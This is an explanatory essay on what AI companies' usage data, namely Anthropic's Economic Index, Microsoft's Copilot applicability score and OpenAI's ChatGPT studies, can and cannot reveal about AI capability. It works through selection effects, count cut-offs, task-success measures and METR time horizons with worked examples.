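# What AI companies' usage data shows about AI capability: the Anthropic Economic Index, the ChatGPT studies and Microsoft's Copilot study

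## How chats become statistics about work, and Microsoft's Copilot score

Usage data are records of what people ask an AI system to do. Chatbot companies keep the conversations private and publish totals and shares. Anthropic's Economic Index series began in February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, and OpenAI followed in September with *How People Use ChatGPT*. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft released *Working with AI* in July 2025, and Counts, Chen and colleagues, also at Microsoft, applied its method to workplace chats in *AI in the Enterprise* (May 2026).

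Economists use these figures to study how AI enters work. Many readers also take them as evidence of what AI can do, but the figures alone don't show how closely the number of people using AI for a task reflects how well AI does it.

Capability is what a model can do when given a task and a fair attempt. A model that can translate a medieval Latin charter has that capability even if no user ever asks for a translation. Use is what people ask models to do. In Anthropic's first sample, 37.2% of queries to its chatbot Claude matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. Exposure describes jobs, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) separates two forms of it in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help with or complete. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues predicted in *GPTs are GPTs* that 80% of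 US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. Observed exposure is based on usage data. Handa and colleagues found that, for about 36% of occupations, at least a quarter of the tasks appeared in the Claude chats they studied.

### From conversations to shares

The three companies make their statistics in broadly the same way. Each starts with a sample of conversations. Handa and colleagues, for example, took one million from Claude's free and Pro plans. A classifier, here a language model with written instructions, then labels each conversation.

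The labels for work come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. It lists nearly 20,000 tasks that people do in their jobs and groups them into broader categories. Economists, for instance, compile and analyze data to explain economic phenomena and forecast market trends. This task falls under "Analyze market or industry conditions", a category that 29 occupations share, including marketing managers and credit analysts. O*NET has 332 categories at this level, called Intermediate Work Activities, or work activities for short.

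Anthropic's classifier assigns each conversation a single task. The full list of tasks is too long to search at once, so the classifier works down a tree of increasingly narrow groups. Microsoft's classifier picks out every work activity that fits. Tomlinson and colleagues preferred work activities, which are broader than tasks, because a chat log does not reveal the user's job. More than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks, and a request for a few lines of code does not show which of those occupations the user belongs to, if any. All of these studies share this limitation. A question about diet counts toward the work of dietitians even when the person asking only wants to lose weight.

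The companies then discard whatever is rare. Handa and colleagues drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, so that no individual's activity shows in the results. The companies report the rest as percentages, so a task's share can fall even while the number of chats about it grows. Counts and colleagues found that the share of information-seeking fell 5% between June and September 2025, but noted that other kinds of use might simply have increased.

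The minimum count strongly affects how much work appears in the logs. Tomlinson and colleagues tried several cut-offs on their own data. When a work activity had to make up at least 1% of chats to count, almost no American worker had half of their work represented. With a cut-off of 0.01%, almost every worker did. Anthropic's 36% is an absolute statement about how much of the economy AI touches. Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that usage data cannot support such statements, though it can be used to rank occupations against one another.

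Anyone who reads such percentages as evidence about AI's abilities relies on at least one of these inferences:

- From use to ability: many people bring a task to AI, so AI must do it well. But people can also ask for something and get a poor answer.
- From absence of use to inability: a task hardly appears in the logs, so AI cannot do it. But users may never have thought of asking, may lack permission at work, or may take the task to a different product.
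- From changing use to changing ability: a task's share rises, so the models must have improved at it. But a new group of users or a new feature can produce the same rise.

All of this usage data is subject to a selection effect, meaning that it is distorted because users choose which tasks to bring to the AI. Microsoft's study is a good test of what such data can show, because its researchers tried to measure success as well as use.

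### Microsoft's applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues studied about 200,000 conversations that people in the US had with Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half are a random sample of all chats, and the other half are a random sample of chats in which the user clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

The researchers label each conversation twice, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train someone to use equipment. User goals indicate work that AI assists, while AI actions indicate work that a third party, such as a help desk, might otherwise have done. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of labels did not overlap. Buying goods or services was a user goal 118 times as often as it was an AI action, and training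 others to use equipment was an AI action 16 times as often as it was a user goal. Using a single label would have mixed goals with actions and credited the AI with doing tasks it had only explained.

The labels are noisy. Three of the authors labeled a sample of conversations by hand without seeing the classifier's output. Agreement was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For user goals in the 100 test conversations, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 between pairs of people and from 0.35 to 0.44 between each person and the classifier. The authors found even moderate agreement encouraging, because it is often debatable whether a work activity fits a chat.

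To measure success, the researchers had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the AI had completed the user's task fully, partly or not at all. Only full completion counts as success. They checked these verdicts against user feedback and found that work activities with higher completion rates also tended to get more thumbs-up clicks (a correlation above 0.75). Writing, editing and looking things up did well on both measures, while visual design and data analysis did badly. These measures show whether an answer looked finished to a model or pleased a user, not whether it was right.

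The classifier also rates scope, meaning how much of a work activity a chat covers, on six levels from "none" to "complete". A chat in which Copilot edits a whole report covers much of the activity "Edit written documents or materials", while a question about what a mitochondrion is covers very little of "Research biological or ecological phenomena". The classifier's scope ratings agreed only weakly with those of the human raters, and in one pairing the agreement was no better than chance.

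The applicability score of an occupation combines these parts. For user goals it is

score = Σ w × 1[f ≥ 0.0005] × c × s

where the sum runs over all the work activities in the job. The weight w is the activity's share of the job, and the weights add up to one. They come from O*NET's surveys of workers, with a task that workers rate 5 for importance counting twice as much as one they rate 4. The bracket equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of chat activity (f) and 0 if it does not. The completion rate is c, and s is the fraction of the activity's chats with at least moderate scope. The researchers repeat the sum for AI actions and average the two results.

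Take an invented job, exhibition assistant, with invented figures for user goals:

| Work activity | Weight | Share of chats | Completion | Scope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing texts | 0.5 | 2% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Designing visual displays | 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Installing displays | 0.2 | 0.04% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

The user-goal score is 0.33. If the AI-action score is 0.21, the job's final score is 0.27, about the average for office and administrative work in the real data. Now suppose that a few more people in a sample of 100,000 ask how to hang a picture, and the last activity's share rises from 0.04% to 0.05%, which reaches the cut-off. The activity now contributes 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.09, and the final score rises to 0.315, higher than the average of any major occupational group in the study, although the chatbot has not improved.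 Above the cut-off, an activity's share doesn't affect the score, even if the share of writing doubles.

In the current version of the paper, revised in October 2026, interpreters and translators have the highest score, 0.49. Nearly all of their work activities pass the cut-off (0.98), Copilot completed 88% of the matching tasks, and 57% of the matches had at least moderate scope. The score is the product of these three numbers, so 0.49 does not mean that AI can do half of an interpreter's job. Historians (0.46), writers and authors (0.45) and sales representatives of services (0.45) follow. Phlebotomists, who draw blood, and hazardous materials removal workers are near the bottom, both with 0.02.

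The researchers have revised the ranking since 2025 without adding new chats. The original list, reprinted in Fortune by Fore (2026) in *Microsoft researchers have revealed the 40 jobs most exposed to AI*, ranked passenger attendants third and ticket agents ninth. In the revised list, passenger attendants are twelfth and ticket agents are no longer in the top 40. One change was that the researchers now exclude physical tasks when they score what the AI itself performs, because an activity such as "Provide general assistance" covers both answering questions and carrying bags.

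The scores agree fairly well with the earlier forecast by Eloundou and colleagues, whose human raters judged which tasks a language model could help people do in half the time. The correlation is 0.73 across occupations and 0.91 across the broadest occupational groups. People therefore brought Copilot roughly the kinds of work that the raters had expected a language model to help with. Part of this agreement is to be expected, because both measures rate desk work high and manual work low. A correlation of 0.73 also leaves almost half of the variation between occupations unexplained.

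### The list of doomed jobs

Within weeks of its release, the press was presenting the ranking as a forecast of job losses. In July 2025 Windows Central, a technology site, published a story headlined *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles*. FOX 29's *Study reveals jobs most, least likely to be taken by AI* (2025) described dozens of professions as "highly vulnerable to replacement". Morris (2025), also for Fortune, presented the jobs at the bottom of the list as safe in *20 jobs and careers AI is unlikely to ever touch*. That headline assumes that AI can't do work people didn't use Copilot for, and it extends a finding from nine months of chats with one product to all future AI.

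Kiran Tomlinson, the study's first author, told Fortune that the research does not indicate that AI "can fully perform any single occupation". The researchers gave a longer reply in a Microsoft blog post, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, on August 21, 2025. They wrote that the study draws no conclusions about the elimination of jobs and that the paper had warned against drawing any. O*NET may list "writing reports" as a task, but it leaves out the judgment and expertise needed to do it well. The study also covers only chatbots, not robots or self-driving trucks.

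The paper also cites the history of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The effect on a job depends on employers' decisions, which chat logs don't record.

The researchers later also changed the paper's subtitle from *Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI* to *Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations*. The new wording is closer to what the formula computes, the overlap between successful chats and job descriptions. In August 2026 BLS made the score one of five inputs to its official exposure categories, but warned that high exposure does not necessarily mean falling employment and low exposure does not make an occupation safe.

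### What the score shows about capability

The reply dealt with jobs, not with whether the ranking shows what AI is good at. The paper's appendix is more useful on that question than its headline results. Completion and scope are the parts of the formula that bear on capability, and they don't change the ranking much. Ranking occupations without them, only by how much of their work passes the 0.05% cut-off, gives an order whose agreement with the final ranking is 0.88, where 1 means the same order.

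Ranking occupations by completion rate alone would often give a different order. The completion rate is 74% for mathematicians and 95% for phlebotomists, but mathematicians score 0.39 and phlebotomists 0.02, because nine-tenths of a mathematician's work appears in the logs and only about a twentieth of a phlebotomist's does. Building and grounds cleaning has the highest completion rate of all the major groups and one of the lowest scores. Completion rates are high for phlebotomy and cleaning because people brought Copilot the few parts of those jobs that a chatbot can handle, so the rates don't show that Copilot was better at cleaning than at mathematics.

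Tomlinson and colleagues defend the weight they give to use by arguing that if many people keep returning to Copilot for an activity, it is probably helping them, so use at this scale is some evidence of success. That is reasonable for writing and looking things up, where use and completion are both high. But many users also asked for visual design work, which Copilot often failed to complete, so inferring its ability from use would be wrong there. Judged by the cut-off alone, graphic designers and special effects artists rank in the top 3% of occupations. The full score, which takes those failures into account, moves such jobs down to somewhere between the top 25% and the top 55%.

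The absence of an activity from the chats is also weak evidence that AI can't help with it. Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, average 0.06, the same as agricultural workers, and food preparation and serving occupations (0.17) score above legal ones (0.13). This is probably because the public used a free chatbot more readily for recipes than for legal work, not because the model was less able to help with contracts than with catering. Almost half of the work activities of consulting firms' employees were missing from the workplace chats that Counts and colleagues studied, and they present this gap as room for adoption to grow.

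Average scores rose almost every month from January to September 2024, mostly because users brought a wider range of tasks. Completion improved a little, and scope stayed roughly flat. The researchers think new users probably accounted for the wider range, because a separate analysis of Bing Copilot over the same months found that individual users narrowed their range of tasks over time. A rising score can therefore reflect a change in who uses Copilot rather than a change in the model.

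The study establishes only a minimum level of capability. Where an activity was common and Copilot usually completed it, as with editing text or explaining a procedure, a free chatbot in 2024 could handle ordinary requests for it. A score near zero does not show that AI was incapable of the activity.

This lower bound is also dated, because every chat in the study predates the models of 2025 and 2026. The authors call this their main limitation and point in particular to the arrival of software agents. The workplace study by Counts and colleagues extends the method to February 2026, but comparing the two studies would not show how much the models alone improved. A different model labeled the later chats, which come from a different product with access to company files and from people who were nearly all at work.

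## What the Anthropic Economic Index shows about Claude's abilities

Every few months since early 2025, Anthropic has measured how people use Claude, each time against the same list of O*NET tasks. Its Economic Index therefore covers several generations of models, unlike the Copilot study. The first reports recorded which tasks people brought to Claude and whether they handed the work over or did it with Claude. The January 2026 report added whether Claude appeared to succeed and how long the work would have taken a person.

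### Task coverage

Computer and mathematical work made up 37.2% of the chats in the February 2025 report but employs about 4% of American workers. The report's main measure is task coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the data above the minimum count. Handa and colleagues found that 36% of occupations had coverage of at least a quarter, 11% had coverage of at least half, and 4% had coverage of at least three-quarters.

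Some tasks are missing from the data because a chatbot cannot do them, but others are missing for different reasons. A quarter of physical therapists' tasks appeared because people asked Claude about research and patient education. Hands-on treatment, which a chatbot cannot give, did not appear. Three-quarters of foreign language and literature teachers' tasks appeared, but writing grant proposals did not, even though a language model can draft them. Perhaps few teachers asked for this, or perhaps the classifier, which assigns each chat a single task, filed such requests under another occupation whose tasks include grant writing.

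The same report has some better evidence about ability, from users' choices between models. Users leaned toward Claude 3.5 Sonnet for coding, which outside evaluations had also found it strong at, and toward the older Claude 3 Opus for creative writing and teaching materials. People who can switch models can compare them on the same work, so their preferences are some evidence of which model does that work better, though not of how good either model is.

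In January 2026, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) put the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks covered at 49%, up from 36%. Some of the rise may be real, but the later figure can't show how much, because it combines the tasks from all the samples so far, and a task that has once passed the minimum count stays in the total. If 100 rare tasks each had an even chance of reaching 15 conversations in any one sample, about 50 of them would be counted after one sample, 75 after two and 94 after four, even if what people do didn't change.

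It also can't fall, and when it stops rising, we learn little about Claude's abilities. In its March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found the 49% almost unchanged, because nearly every task in the new sample had appeared in earlier ones. Yet Anthropic had released two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since the previous sample.

### The same models, used unequally

In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) added data to the Index on use per head by country and on API traffic (requests that other companies' software sends to Claude). A country's usage index is its share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025, so its use per working-age person was about twice the world average. Across countries, Anthropic found that 1% higher GDP per head went with about 0.7% higher use per head.

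Differences in Claude's ability explain little of this variation, since people in rich and poor countries use the same models. Claude may work less well in some languages, which could account for part of the gap between countries but not for the gaps between US states, where the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs explains nearly two-thirds of the variation. Local tastes also matter, so heavier use for a task in one country is not evidence that Claude does it better there. Brazilians, for example, use Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average, according to Anthropic's summary of the September findings.

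API traffic differs from chat mainly in how people delegate work to Claude. Anthropic labels a conversation automation when the user gives Claude a task to complete, and augmentation when the two work on it together or the user wants to learn something. About three-quarters of API traffic is automation. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, the automated share rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, and Anthropic suggested that better models and more practiced users might both have contributed. By November the share had fallen to 45%, although the models had not become worse. Anthropic suggested that new product features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. It had also switched to a newer model for labeling the chats, which can shift such figures slightly.

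### Task success and effective coverage

The January 2026 report comes closest to measuring ability. Anthropic sampled one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from a week in November 2025, when most of the chats ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary of the report. Anthropic then used Claude to assess from each transcript whether Claude had completed the task, and to estimate how long a competent professional would have needed without AI.

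By this measure Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. Part of the difference arises because a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, in which the user can clarify and correct, while an API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

Success also varied with the kind of request. Claude succeeded in 78% of conversations about managing everyday life but in only 61% of a large group of software requests, even though coding is its most common use. The software requests would have taken a person 3.3 hours on average, compared with 1.8 hours for the everyday ones. A popular task can therefore have a low success rate if people bring difficult versions of it.

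With success rates, Anthropic could also improve on task coverage. Its new measure, effective coverage, is the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

effective coverage = Σ (task's share of working time × Claude's success rate on it)

If a covered task fills 60% of a job's day and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time, that task alone adds 48 percentage points to the job's score, however many small tasks are missing from the data. Data entry workers score high because, although only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, one of them is reading source documents and entering the data, which takes up most of their time. Microbiologists score lower than their task coverage would suggest, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that fills their days.

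Effective coverage is the better of the two measures, but it assumes that success in a chat means success at the job. Radiologists rise in the ranking because chats matched to interpreting and reporting on images tend to succeed. Those chats may come from patients or students, and a hospital can't rely on an explanation as a diagnosis just because it satisfied a student. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about teachers, since a chat matched to the task of giving a lecture does not clearly shorten any lecture.

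### Deriving a task horizon

The January report also uses the two estimates together to work out a task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled professionals to do a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then give the same tasks to each model and fit a curve to the results:

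p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The number a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when a = b ln t, so the horizon is e^(a/b). With b = 1 and a = 0.69, for example, a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, and its horizon is two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI can run on its own.

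For O*NET tasks with at least 100 conversations, Anthropic plotted success rate against the average time the task would take a human and fitted a straight line. In API traffic, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours, well beyond most of the data.

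That extrapolation is sensitive to the slope of the line. If the line passes through the average chat, with 3.1 hours of human work and 67% success, it has to drop by about one percentage point an hour to reach 50% at 19 hours. A drop of one and a half points an hour would be hard to distinguish from that on a chart of noisy averages, but it would put the horizon at about 14 hours.

For comparison, Anthropic quotes METR's time horizons of 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which was released just after the sample was collected. The Sonnet 4.5 figure is the right one to use, since most of the chats were with that model.

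| | METR's benchmark | API traffic | Claude.ai chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tasks | METR, the same for every model | Companies and developers | Individual users |
| Human time | Mostly timed experts | Claude's estimate | Claude's estimate |
| Success | Mostly automatic scoring | Claude's verdict | Claude's verdict |
| One attempt | An agent working through many steps | One prompt, one response | A whole conversation |
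| 50% horizon | 2 hours | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours (extrapolated) |

The API figure is close to METR's, but the methods differ so much that this may be a coincidence. The Claude.ai figure measures a person and a model working together. Anthropic suggests that users are breaking long tasks into smaller steps and correcting Claude after each one, so a 19-hour horizon does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 could do 19 hours of work from a single instruction.

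METR's measure has since had problems too. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. The set then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) also calculated that fitting a different but reasonable curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

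The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same amount also doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

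In November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

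### The selection effect

METR gives different models the same tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own and may choose differently when the model changes. Anthropic warns about this in its January report. If people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate overstates what Claude can do across all tasks. A stronger model might not score higher, because people might give it harder tasks.

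A simple example with invented numbers shows how a better model can end up with a lower score.

| | Success on short tasks | Success on long tasks | Short tasks as share of use | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 40% | 90% | 76% |
| Successor | 90% | 60% | 40% | 72% |

In a hypothetical example, 90% of the tasks users give an old model are short and 10% are long. The model succeeds at 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones, so its observed success rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76%. Its successor is better at both, succeeding at 90% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, but users now trust it with more long tasks, which make up 60% of the total. The observed success rate therefore falls to 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%. The successor would have scored 87% on the old mix of tasks, and the old model would have scored only 56% on the new mix.

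Researchers can correct for such a change by comparing the models on a fixed mix of tasks, but only if the task labels reflect what changed, and O*NET labels often don't. Correcting a software error, for example, counts as one task whether it means fixing one line or reworking a whole program. If users move from small fixes to large ones, the success rate for that task can fall even as the model improves, and reweighting the O*NET tasks won't reveal this.

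The success rate can also understate Claude's ability. People on Claude.ai are more likely than API customers to bring tasks they couldn't complete alone, which may leave out the easy work they do themselves. API customers pick tasks that suit automation. The success rate could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of ability, and the logs alone aren't enough to tell which. The choice of tasks seems to affect comparisons between countries in a similar way. Countries with more sophisticated prompts tend to have lower success rates, which Anthropic explains by saying that better-educated populations attempt harder tasks.

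### Stronger models, simpler prompts

The March 2026 report is a good test of whether trends in use follow trends in ability. Its sample covers February 5 to 12, three months after the previous one. Opus 4.5 had been available for most of those three months, and Opus 4.6 was released during the sampling. Paying Claude.ai users had about half of their conversations with Opus models. On METR's benchmark, the time horizon had risen from 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

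The work on Claude.ai nevertheless became slightly simpler. Anthropic values a task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it, and the average task value fell from $49.3 to $47.9. The education needed to understand a typical prompt dropped from 12.2 years to 11.9, and the time a person would need for the task fell by about two minutes.

Coding moved from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generates much of the traffic. At the same time, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Many new users asked about sports results, the weather and products to buy. None of these changes reflects what Opus 4.6 could do, but someone who saw only the Claude.ai averages could easily have concluded that progress had stalled.

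In the same data, success also depends on the user. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The longer-standing users might just have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow kinds of request, such as valuing a particular company. The difference fell to about 3 points, or about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the purpose of the chat and the country.

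The long-standing users may have learned from experience to ask for things in ways that work. They may also have been more skilled from the start, or people for whom Claude worked badly may have left. In each case, the success rate depends on the users as well as the model, so it can rise or fall as the users change.

Comparing models by their success rates would be risky for a similar reason. A stronger model may look no better than a weaker one if users give it harder work. Users pick Opus more often for well-paid work. On Claude.ai, they used it for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks.

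### The product around the model

Some differences in use come from the product the model runs in. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report comparing Claude Code with ordinary chats and with Cowork, an agent for general office work. A classifier rated how much decision-making users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average.

Claude Code users also choose the strongest models far more often, so the gap in how much users left to Claude might have reflected the models' ability. But when Anthropic looked only at sessions that ran on Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code is built for delegation, and that leads people to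 delegate more. The rating does not measure whether the resulting post was any good.

### Observed and theoretical exposure

Anthropic's labor-market paper of March 2026 compares how people use Claude with a forecast of what language models could do. The forecast, called theoretical exposure, is based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could help a person do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software, and 0 otherwise. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94%, while observed exposure, which Anthropic calculated from its own logs, is 33%.

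Anthropic concludes that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability", but the gap it measures is mostly in how much people use AI, and some of it comes from how Anthropic built the measure. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic, so work that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot is left out. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentation gets half. If programmers did all their tasks together with Claude and automated none of them, their observed exposure would be 50%.

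Model limitations may explain part of the gap, as Anthropic says, but laws, missing software links and the need for a human check may also contribute. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues rated this task fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed it up, but it never appeared in the Claude data.

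The theoretical figure isn't a fixed ceiling either, because it reflects the language models of early 2023. It measures whether AI can make a person faster at a task, not whether AI can do the task alone. About 97% of observed Claude use falls on tasks that the raters considered feasible and the other 3% on tasks they had ruled out, so the forecast predicted fairly well where people would use AI.

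How much people use Claude for a task doesn't depend only on how important the task is. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research-related sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

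For the June report, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 users' answers to their usage data. Across occupations, the answers were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. This fits the idea that the usage logs miss work that AI can do, but the respondents are far from typical. About 30% work in computer and mathematical jobs, only 12% are women, and Anthropic left out people who rarely use Claude. Many also do only some of the tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation.

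Their answers are also opinions about capability, and they vary with experience. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year, often because they thought AI lacked judgment and knowledge of the context. People who more often handed over whole tasks gave higher estimates. They may have learned how much Claude can do by delegating, or they may have delegated because they already believed it could do the work.

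## What the ChatGPT studies show, and OpenAI's comparison with a benchmark

Claude's users program far more than most people do, so Claude's logs give a narrow picture of what the public wants from AI. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. Most of OpenAI's studies cover only what users ask for, but one from December 2026 also compares usage with scores on a capability benchmark.

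### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks the growth of the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025 and sorts a sample of messages by topic and purpose. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and some of those six were also affiliated with Duke or Harvard.

Harvard's research institute D3 puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million and doesn't explain the difference. The difference hardly matters for the results, because even with 1.1 million conversations, chance would shift a share of 4% by only about 0.04 percentage points. Mislabeled conversations and missing groups of users can shift it much more.

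To protect privacy, the researchers read no messages and had language models label them instead. To compare occupations, they used a data clean room, a secure system that let them see only grouped results. The labels cover what users wanted and whether they seemed satisfied, but nobody checked whether ChatGPT's answers were right.

The study divides messages into asking, doing and expressing. Asking (49% of messages) means seeking information or advice. Doing (40%) means having ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft, a plan or a program. Expressing (11%) covers personal reflection and play. A question about how to word a complaint is asking, and a request to write the complaint is doing. Both require much the same ability from ChatGPT, so a rise in asking would not mean that the models had become worse at completing tasks.

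Work and personal use of ChatGPT both grew, but personal use grew faster. Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, work messages more than tripled while non-work messages grew about eightfold. At those rates, 47 work messages and 53 non-work messages would become 141 and 424, so work's share would fall to a quarter even though the number of work messages had tripled.

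Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, at about 40% of work messages. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. These users had already decided what to say and could compare the result with the original. Heavy use of this kind is some evidence that ChatGPT improves drafts, but much weaker evidence that it can write a good report from a one-line instruction.

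### Why the coding shares differ so much

Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, according to eDiscovery Today's *Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025), a summary of the paper. Handa and colleagues reported 37.2% for Claude, which appears to be the comparable figure.

The two numbers measure different things, however. Claude's is based on conversations and covers every task that belongs to computer and mathematical occupations, including some that involve no programming, while ChatGPT's is based on messages and covers only programming. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) compared the same occupational category in both companies' data and found 36% for Claude and less than 8% for ChatGPT, so Claude's share was still at least four and a half times as large.

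Claude's strength at coding probably explains some of this, because programmers have a reason to choose the chatbot that codes best. But coding's share of messages also depends on how much people use a product for other things. Suppose two chatbots each answer 10 million coding messages a day, equally well. The first also receives 230 million messages about recipes, homework and holidays, and the second receives 17 million. Coding makes up 4.2% of the first chatbot's messages and 37% of the second's.

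ChatGPT's small share of messages about programming is still a large number. People were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 4.2% of that is roughly 100 million. So the gap between the two chatbots' shares mainly shows that Claude attracted a specialized group of users and ChatGPT a general one. It can't show whether one company's models were better at programming, or by how much.

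### Coding's share fell as coding models improved

OpenAI now updates these statistics through a program called Signals. Version 3.0, released on October 26, 2026, draws on one million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined all 24 files in the release and found large shifts.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
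|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The 4.6% includes math and data analysis, so programming alone accounts for less. Over the same two years, coding models improved greatly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, for example, reports that the model, released in April 2026, beat its predecessor on an internal coding test whose tasks would take a human expert a median of 20 hours. Anyone who used the share of use to measure ability would have concluded that the models had got worse at coding.

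The number of technical requests probably rose even though their share fell. The growth figures for work and non-work messages imply that total volume increased more than fivefold between June 2024 and June 2025. If total volume has not fallen since, the number of technical messages has nearly doubled, to about 26 for every 13.5 sent in July 2024. Writing's share has fallen by more than a third, but the number of writing messages has probably tripled.

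Much of the most demanding coding is also missing from the data. Signals covers ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. It leaves out the business and education plans that institutions manage, and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use. OpenAI removes people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let it train on their data. Programmers who work with confidential code may be especially likely to refuse.

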